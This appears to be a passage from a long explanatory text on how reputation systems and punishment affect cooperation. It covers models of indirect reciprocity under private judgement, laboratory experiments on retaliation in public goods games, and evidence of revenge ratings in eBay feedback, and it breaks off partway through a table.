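Without a shared record, each trader keeps his own opinions of the others, and one observer may see a justified refusal where another sees an offence. *We both think you did wrong* (Krellner and Han, 2023) identifies this disagreement as the main reason that models of reputation do worse when people judge privately. Suppose four traders, A, B, C and D, all think well of each other, and all would excuse a refusal to help a bad trader. A then helps someone, but B misreads what happened and marks A as bad.

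1. B meets A and refuses him. B considers this justified.
2. C saw A's act correctly and thinks A is good. To her, B has refused a good trader, so she marks B as bad.
3. C meets B and refuses him. D missed the earlier refusal and still thinks B is good, so he marks C as bad.
4. D refuses C, and anyone who still thinks well of C marks D as bad.

B made the only mistake. Everyone else applied the rule correctly to what they had seen, and each refusal gave somebody a reason to refuse in turn.

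Hilbe and colleagues calculated how likely a population is to recover from one such error if everybody sees every later act and nobody makes another mistake. Under simple standing, it always recovers, because a trader whom someone wrongly considers bad clears his name as soon as he helps anybody. In a market of 50, recovery takes about 50 interactions, or an average of one turn as a donor for each trader.

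Under stern judging, observers think well of a trader for helping someone only if they think well of the person he helped. An observer who is wrong about one trader therefore also misjudges everyone who helps that trader. In a market of N traders, recovery from a single mistake takes N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) − N interactions on average, or about 175 when N is 50. With probability 1/N, or 2% in this example, the market never recovers, and the trader who made the first mistake ends up thinking everyone else is bad while they all think he is bad.

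The 98% chance of recovery assumes that no new errors occur before the market recovers from the first, but in practice they do. If traders see 90% of each other's interactions and misread 5% of what they see, each interaction in a market of 50 produces more than two new misreadings on average. Under stern judging, traders' opinions of each other then become random.

The next table shows the share of good opinions that each rule leads to if everyone uses it and observers assign the wrong label 2% of the time. This is also the share of encounters in which the donor helps. The figures for private opinions assume that everybody watches every interaction. They combine results from *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) with the earlier copying argument for image scoring.

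| Assessment rule | Good opinions, one shared record | Good opinions, private judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 98% | about 96% |
| Shunning | 50% | about 2% |
| Stern judging | 98% | 50% |

Besides the drop from 98% to 50%, stern judging under private judgement gives traders who never help anyone a good label half the time, so it no longer separates honest traders from cheats. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, praised the rule as unambiguous because every situation has exactly one right action. This becomes a weakness when opinions are private, because the right action depends on a reputation that observers may disagree about.

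### Which rules survive private judgement

Researchers disagree about whether simple standing is good enough. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 50 players who could follow one of the leading eight rules, help everyone or help no one, and who tended to copy players who earned more. Helping cost 1 and gave the recipient 5, with the observation and error rates mentioned above. In the long run, players followed simple standing only 0.5% of the time and stern judging practically never. The population nearly always settled on helping no one.

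Only consistent standing, a rule related to stern judging, did well, with players following it 89% of the time. Unlike stern judging, it requires two bad traders to help each other. Even so, cooperation rarely exceeded 65%, because populations that use this rule recover slowly from each disagreement and new errors occur in the meantime.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's results were more favourable to simple standing. They compared all 16 rules based only on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation to see which are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population using the rule resists a small group using a different one. Simple standing was stable for some ratios of benefit to cost, with nearly full cooperation when errors were rare. Stern judging was not stable at any ratio or error rate.

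They attribute the conflict with the earlier simulations to the difference between the two tests. A stable rule can protect a cooperative market without being able to create one. The simulated populations sometimes fell into universal defection by chance, and simple standing couldn't restore cooperation. The ratio of benefit to cost may also matter, but it probably isn't the main explanation. Murase and Hilbe find that when errors are rare, simple standing is stable only if the benefit is between about one and two times the cost, while the main simulations used a ratio of five. But Hilbe and colleagues also varied the ratio and still found little cooperation under simple standing.

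There is an upper limit of two, even though more valuable help ought to make cooperation easier, because traders may disagree about who is bad. If you refuse a trader whom you consider bad, others who consider him good will hold it against you. When reputation is valuable enough, it becomes safer to help everyone. People who help everyone do no harm themselves, but they also help cheats, who can then spread.

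Simple standing can't rescue a market full of cheats because of a second weakness. It gives a good label to anyone who refuses a bad trader, even a cheat who refuses everybody. In a population with equal numbers of rule-followers, unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors, followers of simple standing considered the defectors good 31% of the time. Another of the leading eight rules differs only in that a bad trader can't earn a good label by refusing another bad trader. Players followed that rule 30% of the time in the simulations, compared with 0.5% for simple standing, although defection was still more common.

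Both sets of results count against punishing people for dealing with a bad trader. When observers accept any help as good, they can agree about the helper even if they disagree about the person he helped. Krellner and Han show how much observers can agree in this way without communicating. If 60% of all opinions are favorable and people form them independently, two observers agree about a given trader 52% of the time. They would always agree if everyone thought well of the same 60% of traders and badly of the rest, even though the share of favorable opinions would still be 60%.

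*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* supports this with a different kind of model, in which reputation and help can take any value on a scale. The leading eight also recover from a disagreement at different speeds in this model, depending mainly on how observers judge a good trader who helps a bad one. But the analysis covers only small departures from full cooperation, so it can't show whether a market would recover from a large one.

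### A shared record or shared opinions

The obvious remedy for disagreement about reputations is a single public record. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that in this case the theory assumes a central authority assigns each new label and the whole population adopts it. If a label is false, everyone still believes it, which hurts the trader more than one person's bad opinion would. But nobody blames those who refuse him, so the damage doesn't spread to other traders' reputations.

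A reputation system can excuse justified refusals only if its record shows that a refusal took place and what standing the refused trader had at the time. Clark and colleagues consider such a record unrealistic for many groups, but a platform that stores every label could look up the trader's past standing. Traders may still read the same record differently. Hilbe and colleagues note that people weigh evidence differently even on online platforms, where everybody has access to the same information. One buyer may ignore a single complaint that another considers decisive.

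Conversation can partly replace a public record. Murase and Hilbe measure agreement by the probability that one trader thinks well of another, given that a third trader does. They prove that no rule can keep cooperation stable if each interaction has just one observer and nobody talks, because opinions are then independent. A donor wants to please the observer, but she can't infer the observer's opinion of the recipient from her own. She does as well by helping someone she considers bad as someone she considers good, so her best policy is to help everyone or no one.

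In the gossip model, traders copy each other's opinions between rounds of trade. Gossip lasting a duration τ reduces disagreement to a fraction e^(−τ) of what independent opinions would produce. With errors of 2% and a benefit of five times the cost, the model's formulas imply that stern judging becomes stable once gossip has removed about 11% of that disagreement. But at that point only 56% of opinions are good. To reach 90%, gossip must remove slightly more than half of the disagreement.

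These calculations cover only newcomers who act differently from the rest. Murase and Hilbe point out that people who judge differently might still undermine a rule that passes this test. Keeping opinions aligned may also take time and effort, which the model leaves out.

### Graded scores and forgiveness

If traders are labeled only "good" or "bad", one misread act can ruin a trader's reputation. If they are instead scored from 0 to 10, with a cutoff of 5, an observer who misreads one act might lower a trader's score from 9 to 8 and still deal with him. *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, presents such graded reputations as a remedy for disagreement between observers' private opinions.

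A score protects only traders well above the cutoff. For someone at 5, one mistake has the same effect as before, and observers who score him on different sides of the cutoff still disagree about whether to refuse him. A score that reacts too slowly also weakens the incentive to behave well. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that, for cooperation to be stable, the benefit of helping must be larger relative to what the helper gives up when reputations respond weakly to behaviour or traders respond weakly to reputations. A long sales history causes the same problem by diluting each new rating.

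Random forgiveness works well between two dealers, but adding it to the leading eight doesn't restore stable cooperation when information is imperfect. This is probably partly because forgiveness, which ends a quarrel between two partners, creates a disagreement when only one of many observers forgives. If B forgives A but C doesn't, and C follows stern judging, C will mark B as bad for helping A.

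### Simple records with tolerance

Clark and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by recording only what a trader did, not whom he did it to. In their model, traders meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma and see only each other's count of past defections. A trader is in good standing until his count reaches a cutoff K, and permanently in bad standing after that. Two traders cooperate if both are in good standing, and otherwise both defect.

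Nobody has to judge whether a refusal was justified, so disagreement about one trader can't affect another's record. But a trader who defects against a cheat gets a mark for it, as under image scoring. The system tolerates the first few marks, so he doesn't lose his standing right away. As with black marks, the cutoff must be low enough to stop a trader with a clean record from cheating freely, but here it must also be high enough for honest traders to keep their standing despite accidents and justified defections.

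The scheme works only for some payoffs. Defecting earns a trader the same mark whoever his partner is, so it lowers his future payoff by the same amount. He will want to cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones only if he gives up less right now by cooperating with the good ones. Clark and colleagues define the gain from cheating an honest partner as g = (T − R)/(R − P) and the loss from being honest with a cheat as l = (P − S)/(R − P). Cooperation under any simple record requires g < l. When lives are long and errors are rare, tolerant cutoffs require the stricter condition g < l/(1 + l).

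With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 1 and l is 0.5, so simple records can't sustain cooperation between the two kinds of dealer in the earlier table. They also can't sustain it in the donation game, where g always equals l. They could with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −4, which make g 0.5 and l 2.5. Trades have payoffs like these when cheating brings little extra profit but trusting a cheat leads to a large loss, as when a craftsman makes an expensive item to order that nobody else would buy.

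Even then, the share of the market in good standing cannot exceed l/(1 + l), or about 71% in the example. A trader who is one mark short of the cutoff has to defect when he meets a cheat, although this ends his good standing. If a share x of the market is in good standing, a trader who keeps his standing can expect x/(1 − x) more honest trades before he meets the next cheat. When x is above the limit, those trades are worth more than he would lose by letting the cheat exploit him, so he stops punishing.

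Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky find in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (2019) that traders can't have a strict incentive to cooperate if they can erase their records, as a new pseudonym lets them do, so a platform would have to prevent this. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020), they show that records can support far more cooperation if they include what both partners did. If a platform added this information, traders could distinguish cheating an honest partner from defecting against someone who was also defecting, without knowing either trader's history. For payoffs like 5, 3, 1 and 0, the added information makes cooperation possible again.

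### When several traders must cooperate

Some deals involve more than two parties, such as a group of suppliers who contribute to one order. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to groups whose members contribute to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor above 1 and shared equally, so each member is tempted to keep his own contribution and still take a share of the others'.

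In groups of three, 656 combinations of a norm and a cooperative strategy were stable when the factor was 2. Only 128 were still stable at 1.1, where cooperation brings very little benefit. All 128 follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Members contribute if everyone else is in good standing, and a good member withholds his contribution if exactly one of the others is bad. As with the leading eight, he stays in good standing after refusing.

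Because the principle requires every partner to be in good standing, false marks do more harm in larger groups. If 2% of honest traders have a false bad mark at any time, a trader in a group of three finds both partners in good standing 96% of the time. In a group of ten, the trader finds all nine in good standing only 83% of the time.

In this model, reducing mistaken bad marks, or accidental failures to contribute, allows many more combinations to reach the highest levels of cooperation, while reducing mistaken good marks mostly adds combinations with low cooperation. By this measure, a platform that can check only some of its labels would do better to check the bad ones.

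Groups can also get stuck with mostly bad reputations. In the two-person models with a shared record, the share of good reputations in a market settles at the same level wherever it starts, because an occasional lucky good label lets others restore their standing. Wei and colleagues found that this fails for 12 of the 128 combinations, in which bad traders have few ways to recover when good partners are scarce. In those cases, the share of good reputations recovers from a shock only if it stays above a tipping point. Otherwise, it keeps falling until almost everyone has a bad reputation, and the market's operators would have to restore enough good records at once to lift the share back above the tipping point.

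## Do people strike back when they are punished?

Real people may not accept retaliation they have earned, as a contrite dealer does. To study how often people strike back, economists and biologists have let volunteers pay to fine each other, usually after a public goods game, in which a group shares the returns from its members' contributions.

### One round in numbers

In the version that Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012) used for *In the long-run we are all dead*, four players each start with 20 units of money and decide at the same time how much to put into a common project. The experimenters multiply the total by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, including the contributor. Each player ends with 32 if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But whatever the others do, a player is 0.6 better off for each unit he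 keeps instead of contributing.

The players then see how much each of them contributed and can give each other punishment points. Each point takes 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Suppose A, B and C each contribute all 20 and D contributes nothing.

| | A | B | C | D | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the contributions | 24 | 24 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| A, B and C each give D two points | 22 | 22 | 22 | 26 | 92 |
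| D gives A three points | 13 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 80 |
| A gives D three points | 10 | 22 | 22 | 14 | 68 |

The first punishment leaves D with 26, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. If he expects the same treatment next time, he will do better by contributing. The group has lost 24 but still has 12 more than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed. After D retaliates, that gain of 12 is gone, and after A responds, the group has less than 80. Each contributor would also have preferred the other two to do the punishing.

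Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter made the experimental case for this kind of punishment in 2000. Nikiforakis (2004) reports in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* that participants who stayed in the same group of four contributed an average of 7.5 out of 20 without punishment and 17 with it. When groups changed every period, punishment raised the average from 3.7 to 11.5. *In Broad Daylight*, by Kamei and Putterman, cites Fehr and Gächter's 2002 follow-up as evidence that many people pay to punish even when they have no strategic reason to.

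In these early experiments, players didn't learn who had punished them, and their identification numbers changed between periods, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess whom to punish. Some free riders apparently guessed and fined a high contributor in the next period.

### An added stage for revenge

Nikiforakis kept Fehr and Gächter's game and added a third stage, in which each player saw how many punishment points every other player had given him and could pay to punish the people who had punished him. In the 2004 version of the study, 60 students played ten periods with this rule and ten with no punishment at all. Some of them, the partners, stayed in the same group of four, while the strangers changed groups every period. Identification numbers changed each period, even among partners, so nobody could hold a grudge against a known person from one period to the next. Another 24 students,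 the control group, could punish but not punish back.

| Average contribution out of 20 | No punishment | Punishment and replies | Punishment only (control group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all periods | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| Strangers, last period | 1.8 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| Partners, all periods | 3.5 | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| Partners, last period | 0.1 | 3.2 | 12.5 |

Two of these figures, 5.0 and 3.2, differ from the averages printed in the 2004 paper because the printed averages don't match the paper's results for individual sessions and groups. The control group was small and contributed more than the others even without punishment (6.9 among strangers and 6.4 among partners), so the last column probably exaggerates the damage that replies did. But the trend over time doesn't depend on that comparison. With replies allowed, contributions among partners fell from about 12 to about 3, and 54%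 of partners contributed nothing in the last period.

Strangers retaliated after 25% of 136 punishments, and partners after 30% of 91. The published article, Nikiforakis (2008), *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, reports a similar overall rate of about a quarter. Most retaliation was at least as harsh as the original punishment. It was harsher in 13% of cases among strangers and 41% among partners.

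Even a one-in-four risk of retaliation considerably raises the cost of punishing. With the payoffs of the worked example, a 30% chance of equal retaliation adds an expected 0.9 units to the 1 unit that each point costs, nearly doubling it. Participants punished less often than those in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, although they had more free riders to punish.

Punishment also had less effect when people did use it. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, 89% of punished partners then contributed more, compared with only 30% in Nikiforakis's, even though punishments among partners were somewhat heavier there. One student spent most of his money on 77 punishment points without getting his group to cooperate, and by the end he had cut his own contribution too. In another group, three members gave all 20 units for most of the experiment while the fourth never gave more than 13. The three hardly punished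 him, and they sharply reduced their own contributions from the seventh period on.

Groups in which people could punish and retaliate earned less than groups without punishment in nine of the ten periods among strangers, and in six of ten among partners. The difference had almost disappeared by the last two periods, because few people were still punishing and few were contributing.

### Chains of retaliation

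Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012), in *I Dare You to Punish Me*, followed each contribution decision with five rounds of punishment, because a single reply stage can't show how long a quarrel would last. The 96 participants played in groups of four. Each started with €20 and could contribute €1 or nothing. Everyone saw who punished whom. They played three periods, each with new partners, and didn't know how many rounds of punishment to expect.

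The researchers counted a vendetta whenever one player punished another, the second struck back and the first punished again. They found 71 of them, about one per group in each period. The vendettas lasted 3.9 rounds on average, and 46% ended only because the fifth round was the last, so some would probably have gone on longer.

Most justified punishments didn't start a vendetta. When a contributor punished a free rider in the first round, a vendetta followed 23% of the time. A vendetta followed about half the time when a free rider punished a contributor, or when punisher and target had made the same choice. An honest seller who receives an undeserved bad rating is in one of these last two situations, and so may be more likely to retaliate than a seller who knows he cheated.

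Cooperation rose from 48% in the first period to 72% in the third despite the vendettas, but the vendettas were expensive. Participants finished with an average of €13.41, whereas they would have kept €20 each if nobody had contributed or punished. Those involved in a vendetta ended with €10.44, and those who stayed out with €17.05. Part of that gap may reflect luck, since players with peaceful partners can avoid vendettas more easily.

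In a second experiment, 42 participants played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, followed by the same five rounds of punishment. Only 12 vendettas occurred in 105 pairings. Buyers and sellers also deal in pairs, but this result is less reassuring about them than it looks, because about 80% of the players cooperated and so gave their partners little reason to punish. The smallest punishment also cost 50 cents, compared with 10 cents in the groups of four, so the number of players wasn't the only difference between the experiments. Pairs can feud when they have less to gain from each other. In *Vendettas*, Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014) had two rivals compete for a prize and found that retaliation led them to very bad outcomes.

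### Holding back to avoid a feud

Vendettas were much rarer in an earlier experiment with no fixed limit on retaliation. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, let punishment continue as long as someone kept punishing and could still pay for it. According to Fehl and colleagues, only about 7% of the groups went through enough rounds for a vendetta to be possible. Players in that experiment could spend all their remaining money on one act of revenge, whereas Fehl and colleagues limited each punishment to a €3 fine. The threat of such severe retaliation may have deterred vendettas.

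When players kept the same identification numbers, so that a feud could continue into later periods, they avoided feuds by punishing free riders much less. Their cooperation and earnings gradually fell below those of groups where nobody could take revenge. The size of the loss in earnings is uncertain, since the study's 2008 version, *Feuds in the Laboratory?*, reported no significant difference in total earnings.

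None of these experiments counted the punishments that people considered and decided against. Researchers infer restraint by comparing treatments, and some of what looks like restraint is only delay. In one treatment of Kamei and Putterman's experiment, players knew that everyone would see who punished in the first punishment stage but not in the second. They lost about a quarter as much to first-stage punishment as players in a comparison treatment without a second stage. But when second-stage punishment is included, total losses in the two treatments were within 11% of each other. Apparently, many players waited until nobody could trace the punishment to them.

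Some of Fehl and colleagues' participants also learned to wait before retaliating. In the second and third periods, when people could guess that the fifth round would be the last, ten of the 96 spent heavily on punishment in that round. Much of this was revenge for fines from rounds 1 to 3 that they had not yet retaliated for.

The threat of retaliation can also discourage bystanders from punishing. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto et al., 2016) describes a one-off game in which one player could take money from another, and a bystander could punish the taker. Bystanders punished much less when the taker could strike back, although takers were about as selfish either way.

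### Thirty periods of open-ended punishment

Punishment might still be worthwhile in the long run if everyone learns to cooperate from the early fights. Engelmann and Nikiforakis tested this over 30 periods with ten groups in each of three treatments. The first treatment had no punishment. The second had one anonymous punishment stage per period, with new identification numbers each time. In the third, players kept the same numbers and could have as many punishment stages as they wanted and could afford.

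| Average per player and period | No punishment | One anonymous stage | Open-ended punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution out of 20 | 5.2 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Earnings, periods 1–15 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Earnings, periods 16–30 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |
| Punishment points, periods 1–15 | none | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Punishment points, periods 16–30 | none | 0.29 | 0.80 |

Open-ended punishment supported contributions almost as well as anonymous punishment did, but spending on it stayed high, and Engelmann and Nikiforakis found no significant gain in earnings over having no punishment. In the anonymous treatment, players needed to punish less and less, and from about the sixteenth period they earned more than players did without punishment.

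Two feuding groups accounted for most of the high punishment, so a typical group in the open-ended treatment may have done reasonably well while a few did very badly. Ten groups per treatment are too few to show whether open-ended punishment is slightly better or slightly worse than none. Earnings under open-ended punishment also didn't differ significantly from those under anonymous punishment.

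### Motives for striking back

A player might strike back to discourage future punishment or simply because he is angry. Nikiforakis (2008) concluded that both motives played a part. The strangers in the 2004 version give some idea of how much each mattered. They changed groups every period and couldn't recognise each other, so striking back did little to protect them from being punished again. They still retaliated against 25% of punishments, not much less than the 30% among partners.

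Bayer (2019) also found that counter-punishment looked more emotional than strategic. He compared versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which punishing was consistent with both players' self-interest within the round with versions in which it wasn't, and found no difference in whether people struck back. But emotional revenge isn't always impulsive, since the players described earlier saved theirs for the last round.

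The reasons for punishing also change as a quarrel goes on. In the first punishment round of Fehl and colleagues' experiment, players mainly reacted to what the other person had contributed. After that, they reacted strongly to how much the other person had just punished them. The researchers' estimates imply that in rounds 2 to 4, each extra unit of punishment received raised the expected punishment in return by 50 to 60%. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) likewise found that retaliation became a motive only in later stages. They also asked bystanders to judge punishments, and found that they favoured retaliation against someone who had punished harshly. So a buyer who gives the worst possible rating for a small fault may anger the seller and lose the sympathy of onlookers.

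People are also more likely to strike back when they disagree about what the rules require. In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) gave some group members a larger benefit from the common project than others, which made it unclear whether fairness called for equal contributions or equal earnings. Punishment in these groups was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud than in groups where everyone benefited equally. In the 2011 version of the study, Nikiforakis and colleagues reported that the cost of feuding cancelled out everything the groups gained from higher cooperation. Second-hand sales can lead to similar disputes, such as when the seller of a lens thinks "used" covers a scratch and the buyer thinks "as described" rules it out.

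### Experiments in which replies did little harm

Players in most of these experiments couldn't talk, so fines came without an explanation. Andrighetto and colleagues argue that without one, punishment looks like a personal attack and invites revenge. They had 192 students in Valencia play in groups of four, keeping the same groups and identification numbers throughout, and varied what the players could say during ten rounds with punishment and counter-punishment.

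In one treatment, a player who could punish could also send a message such as "One should contribute 15", with one of three reasons. Players gave the reason that everyone would be better off in more than 70% of the messages, and warned of consequences in at most 10%. In another treatment, anyone who counter-punished had to write to the target in his own words. A third treatment combined the two. Average contributions were between 14.1 and 15.4 with messages and 10.0 without. Earnings in the last five of these rounds were also higher with messages, though the difference was only marginally significant for the combined treatment.

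The most convincing evidence comes from the group that had to write a message when counter-punishing. Of the four groups, it had the lowest average contribution in the ten rounds before punishment began (8.2) and the highest afterwards. The group that could send fixed messages when punishing is less convincing evidence, because it had already contributed more than most before it could send any.

Revenge did little measurable harm in this laboratory even without talk, so these results don't show that talk makes revenge harmless. In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, contributions averaged 10.7 with punishment alone and 14.5 with punishment and messages. Adding a counter-punishment stage hardly changed either average. Talk seems to have worked mainly because people learned what the others expected of them, and there is some sign that it also reduced counter-punishment.

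Kamei and Putterman found that giving players a second chance to punish can help. Their 324 students at Brown University played 15 periods in fixed groups of four. In one treatment, players saw every first-stage punishment in their group, could punish anyone in a second stage, kept the same identification numbers throughout, and saw a summary of past punishments. They contributed and earned significantly more than players with only one punishment stage. In another treatment, players learned only who had punished them, could strike back only at those people, and got new identification numbers each period with no history. They contributed and earned less than players who had no chance to strike back, but this difference was only marginally significant. Four other treatments with further punishment opportunities showed no significant effect.

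The table compares how letting people reply affected contributions in these experiments.

| Experiment | Who sees a first punishment | Same identities in later periods | Contributions when people can reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikiforakis | target only | no | lower |
| Kamei and Putterman, limited view | target only | no | lower |
| Andrighetto and colleagues, without or with talk | target only | yes | about the same |
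| Engelmann and Nikiforakis | everyone | yes | about the same |
| Kamei and Putterman, full view with history | everyone | yes | higher |

Retaliation did the most harm where only the target saw the punishment and players couldn't recognise each other later, possibly because players aimed their revenge better when everyone could see the punishments. In Kamei and Putterman's full-view treatments with a second stage, players struck back at least three times as hard, point for point, against someone who had punished a good contributor as against someone who had punished a free rider. With the limited view, they struck back more weakly against unfair punishers than against fair ones. There were too few cases for a firm statistical test of these patterns.

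But the full-view treatments differed from the limited-view ones in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of visibility. A reminder of past punishments may matter as much. When Kamei and Putterman added a reminder to the limited-view treatment and changed nothing else, contributions returned to about the level of the groups without a revenge stage. They also note that extra punishment stages didn't help in a full-information treatment run earlier by Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair. Fixed identities don't always help either. In Nikiforakis and Engelmann's experiment, they made people afraid to punish free riders.

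### From fines to ratings

Players in these games must pay to fine someone, but a seller can leave a revenge rating for almost nothing. Nikiforakis cites evidence that people punish more when it costs them less, so an angry seller may be more likely to strike back than a player who has to pay. Fehl and colleagues mention research in which even purely symbolic punishment raised cooperation, so the buyer's first complaint may also encourage cooperation, even though it costs the buyer little.

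Where a site allows one rating per person per trade, whoever rates second can answer a bad rating without getting another in return. Players in the laboratory waited for this advantage when they could guess which round was the last. A seller can do the same by waiting until the buyer has rated or until just before the deadline.

Although ratings are public, the better results in the table may not apply to them, because the players in those experiments knew exactly how much each person had contributed before anyone punished. A stranger who reads the two ratings from the lens sale sees the punishments but not the behaviour that led to them.

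Unlike a fine, a rating also lasts, so how much a buyer fears a revenge rating depends on how she uses her account. Sellers have little reason to care about her record if she only buys and always pays in advance. But if she also sells, a bad rating may hurt her as much as the one she gave hurts the man who sent the scratched lens.

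## What do traders do when they can rate each other back?

On eBay, buyers often had good reason to care about their own ratings. In one sample collected by Bolton and colleagues for *Engineering Trust*, about 65% of traders had both bought and sold, and half had completed at least five trades in each role. eBay combined the ratings from both roles into one score, so a revenge rating that a trader received as a buyer could reduce her later sales.

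### eBay's rules before 2007

Until spring 2007, ratings on eBay worked as follows.

1. After a trade, eBay invited the buyer and the seller to rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, with a short comment.
2. Either could go first. eBay published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could read the first rating before responding.
3. Each could rate the other only once per trade, normally within 90 days.
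4. A rating stayed up unless a court ordered its removal, the buyer had not paid, or both traders agreed to withdraw it.
5. A trader's score was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, counting each partner once.

A seller can judge the trade as soon as the money arrives, while a buyer has to wait for the goods. The seller can therefore rate first, but then he can't retaliate if the buyer rates him badly. Dellarocas and Wood studied 51,062 rare coin auctions from 2002 and found that the seller rated first in 68% of the trades that both sides rated. In the data that Bolton and colleagues collected in 2006 and 2007, the buyer rated first in about 70%. Sellers may have learned to wait, although the later data cover other goods and more countries.

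### Signs of revenge in the order and timing of ratings

Bolton and colleagues analysed about 700,000 trades from seven countries. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of trades (0.7 × 0.7), but both did so in 64%. Sellers rated 87% of the time if the buyer had already rated them and 51% if not.

The ratings also agreed more closely when the seller rated second. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that is 0 for unrelated ratings and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did.

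In 4,924 trades, both sides left a "problematic" rating, meaning negative, neutral or later withdrawn. The seller rated second in more than 85% of these. In another 3,239 trades, only the buyer's rating was problematic, and the buyer had usually waited for the seller to rate first. These figures imply that sellers who rated after receiving a problematic rating left one themselves at least 81% of the time, compared with at most 25% for sellers who rated before the buyer left a problematic rating.

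Some of this contrast would appear even without revenge. A seller who rates first often does so when the payment arrives, before anything can go wrong with the goods. If he waits, he may end up rating after a week of angry messages, when both sides may honestly be dissatisfied. A difficult trade can therefore produce late, negative ratings from both sides.

The speed of the replies is harder to explain this way. When a seller left a negative rating after a negative one from the buyer, the median delay was 0.77 days (about 18 hours). When the buyer's rating had been positive, the median was 2.98 days. A seller with his own complaint has no obvious reason to voice it just after the buyer voices hers. Sellers' complaints in the coin auctions were also mostly about something else, since 81% of their negative comments were about buyers who never paid.

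However, most coin sellers who received a negative rating didn't retaliate. In 129 auctions, the buyer rated first and gave a negative. The seller gave a negative in return in 31 of these, or 24%, and left no rating in 93. Nikiforakis's volunteers retaliated at a similar rate in the laboratory. The high agreement that Bolton and colleagues found comes only from trades in which both sides rated, so it leaves out sellers who didn't respond. But buyers who expected retaliation may not have left a rating, in which case the 24% understates how often sellers would have retaliated.

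The coin sellers were already retaliating in 2002, and eBay didn't introduce mutual withdrawal of ratings until 2004, so bargaining for withdrawal can't have been their only reason. A quick reply is consistent with anger, but it also warns future buyers that the seller retaliates. Dellarocas and Wood note that a bad rating hurts a seller more than a buyer, which gives sellers more reason to become known for retaliating.

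### How to count dissatisfied buyers who say nothing

Buyers left a rating in 68% of the coin auctions, and 99% of those ratings were positive. Dellarocas and Wood wanted to know what the buyers who left no rating thought. Their method uses the fact that buyers are dissatisfied more often in some groups of trades than in others, and that the share who leave no rating varies with dissatisfaction.

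A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose ratings can only be good or bad, and buyers respond as follows.

| | Buyer praises | Buyer complains | Buyer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller praised the buyer | 72% | 2% | 26% |
| Seller complained about the buyer | 40% | 10% | 50% |

Let r be the chance that a satisfied buyer leaves a rating and s the chance that a dissatisfied buyer does. Dividing the share of praise by r gives the share of satisfied buyers, and dividing the share of complaints by s gives the share of dissatisfied ones. The two shares must add up to 1 in each row:

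0.72/r + 0.02/s = 1

0.40/r + 0.10/s = 1

The solution is r = 0.8 and s = 0.2, so 10% of buyers in the first row were dissatisfied, although complaints make up less than 3% of the ratings they left.

The actual model has three levels of satisfaction for each side and estimates buyers' and sellers' reporting habits together. Its basic version, like the example, assumes that a trader's decision to rate doesn't depend on what the partner has written. This is doubtful on eBay, where some traders rate only after their partner has. Bolton and colleagues cite *I Scratched Yours* (Jian, MacKie-Mason and Resnick, 2010), which estimates that traders do this 20 to 23% of the time. If each side waits for the other, neither rates, and the basic model may count their silence as dissatisfaction.

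Dellarocas and Wood therefore built a second version that uses the date of each rating and allows a partner's rating to speed up or slow down the response. With this version, they estimated that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied. Allowing for the partner's influence raised the estimated total share of dissatisfied buyers from 18.5% in the basic version to about 21%.

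### Assumptions behind the 21%

Both versions assume that traders either say nothing or rate truthfully, giving a positive rating for a good trade, a neutral one for mild disappointment and a negative one for a bad trade. Dellarocas and Wood argue that someone who won't meet the same partner again gains nothing by lying. But a seller who leaves a revenge rating for a buyer who paid promptly and behaved well is lying, and the model would count that seller as truly dissatisfied with the trade.

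The assumption also fails when a disappointed buyer leaves a positive rating to be kind. The model counts her as satisfied, so the true share of dissatisfied buyers is probably higher than 21%.

The 21% also doesn't measure cheating, since some buyers had misunderstood the listing or how eBay worked. Most of the dissatisfaction was mild. Before the seller had rated them, mildly dissatisfied buyers had an estimated 2.6% chance of reporting their dissatisfaction, while satisfied buyers had a 68% chance of reporting their satisfaction. For very dissatisfied buyers, the estimate was 79%, though with so few cases it could be anywhere from 52% to 97%. Under the earlier deterrence condition, ratings like these might deter a seller from sending nothing, but would hardly deter him from sending goods slightly worse than he promised.

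### Fear and other reasons for silence

The second version of the model also estimates how a partner's rating changes a trader's behaviour. The table shows how many times faster or slower traders who had not yet rated reported each kind of experience after their partner rated them.

| | Satisfied | Mildly dissatisfied | Very dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, after praise from the seller | 3.3 | 0.37 | 2.5 |
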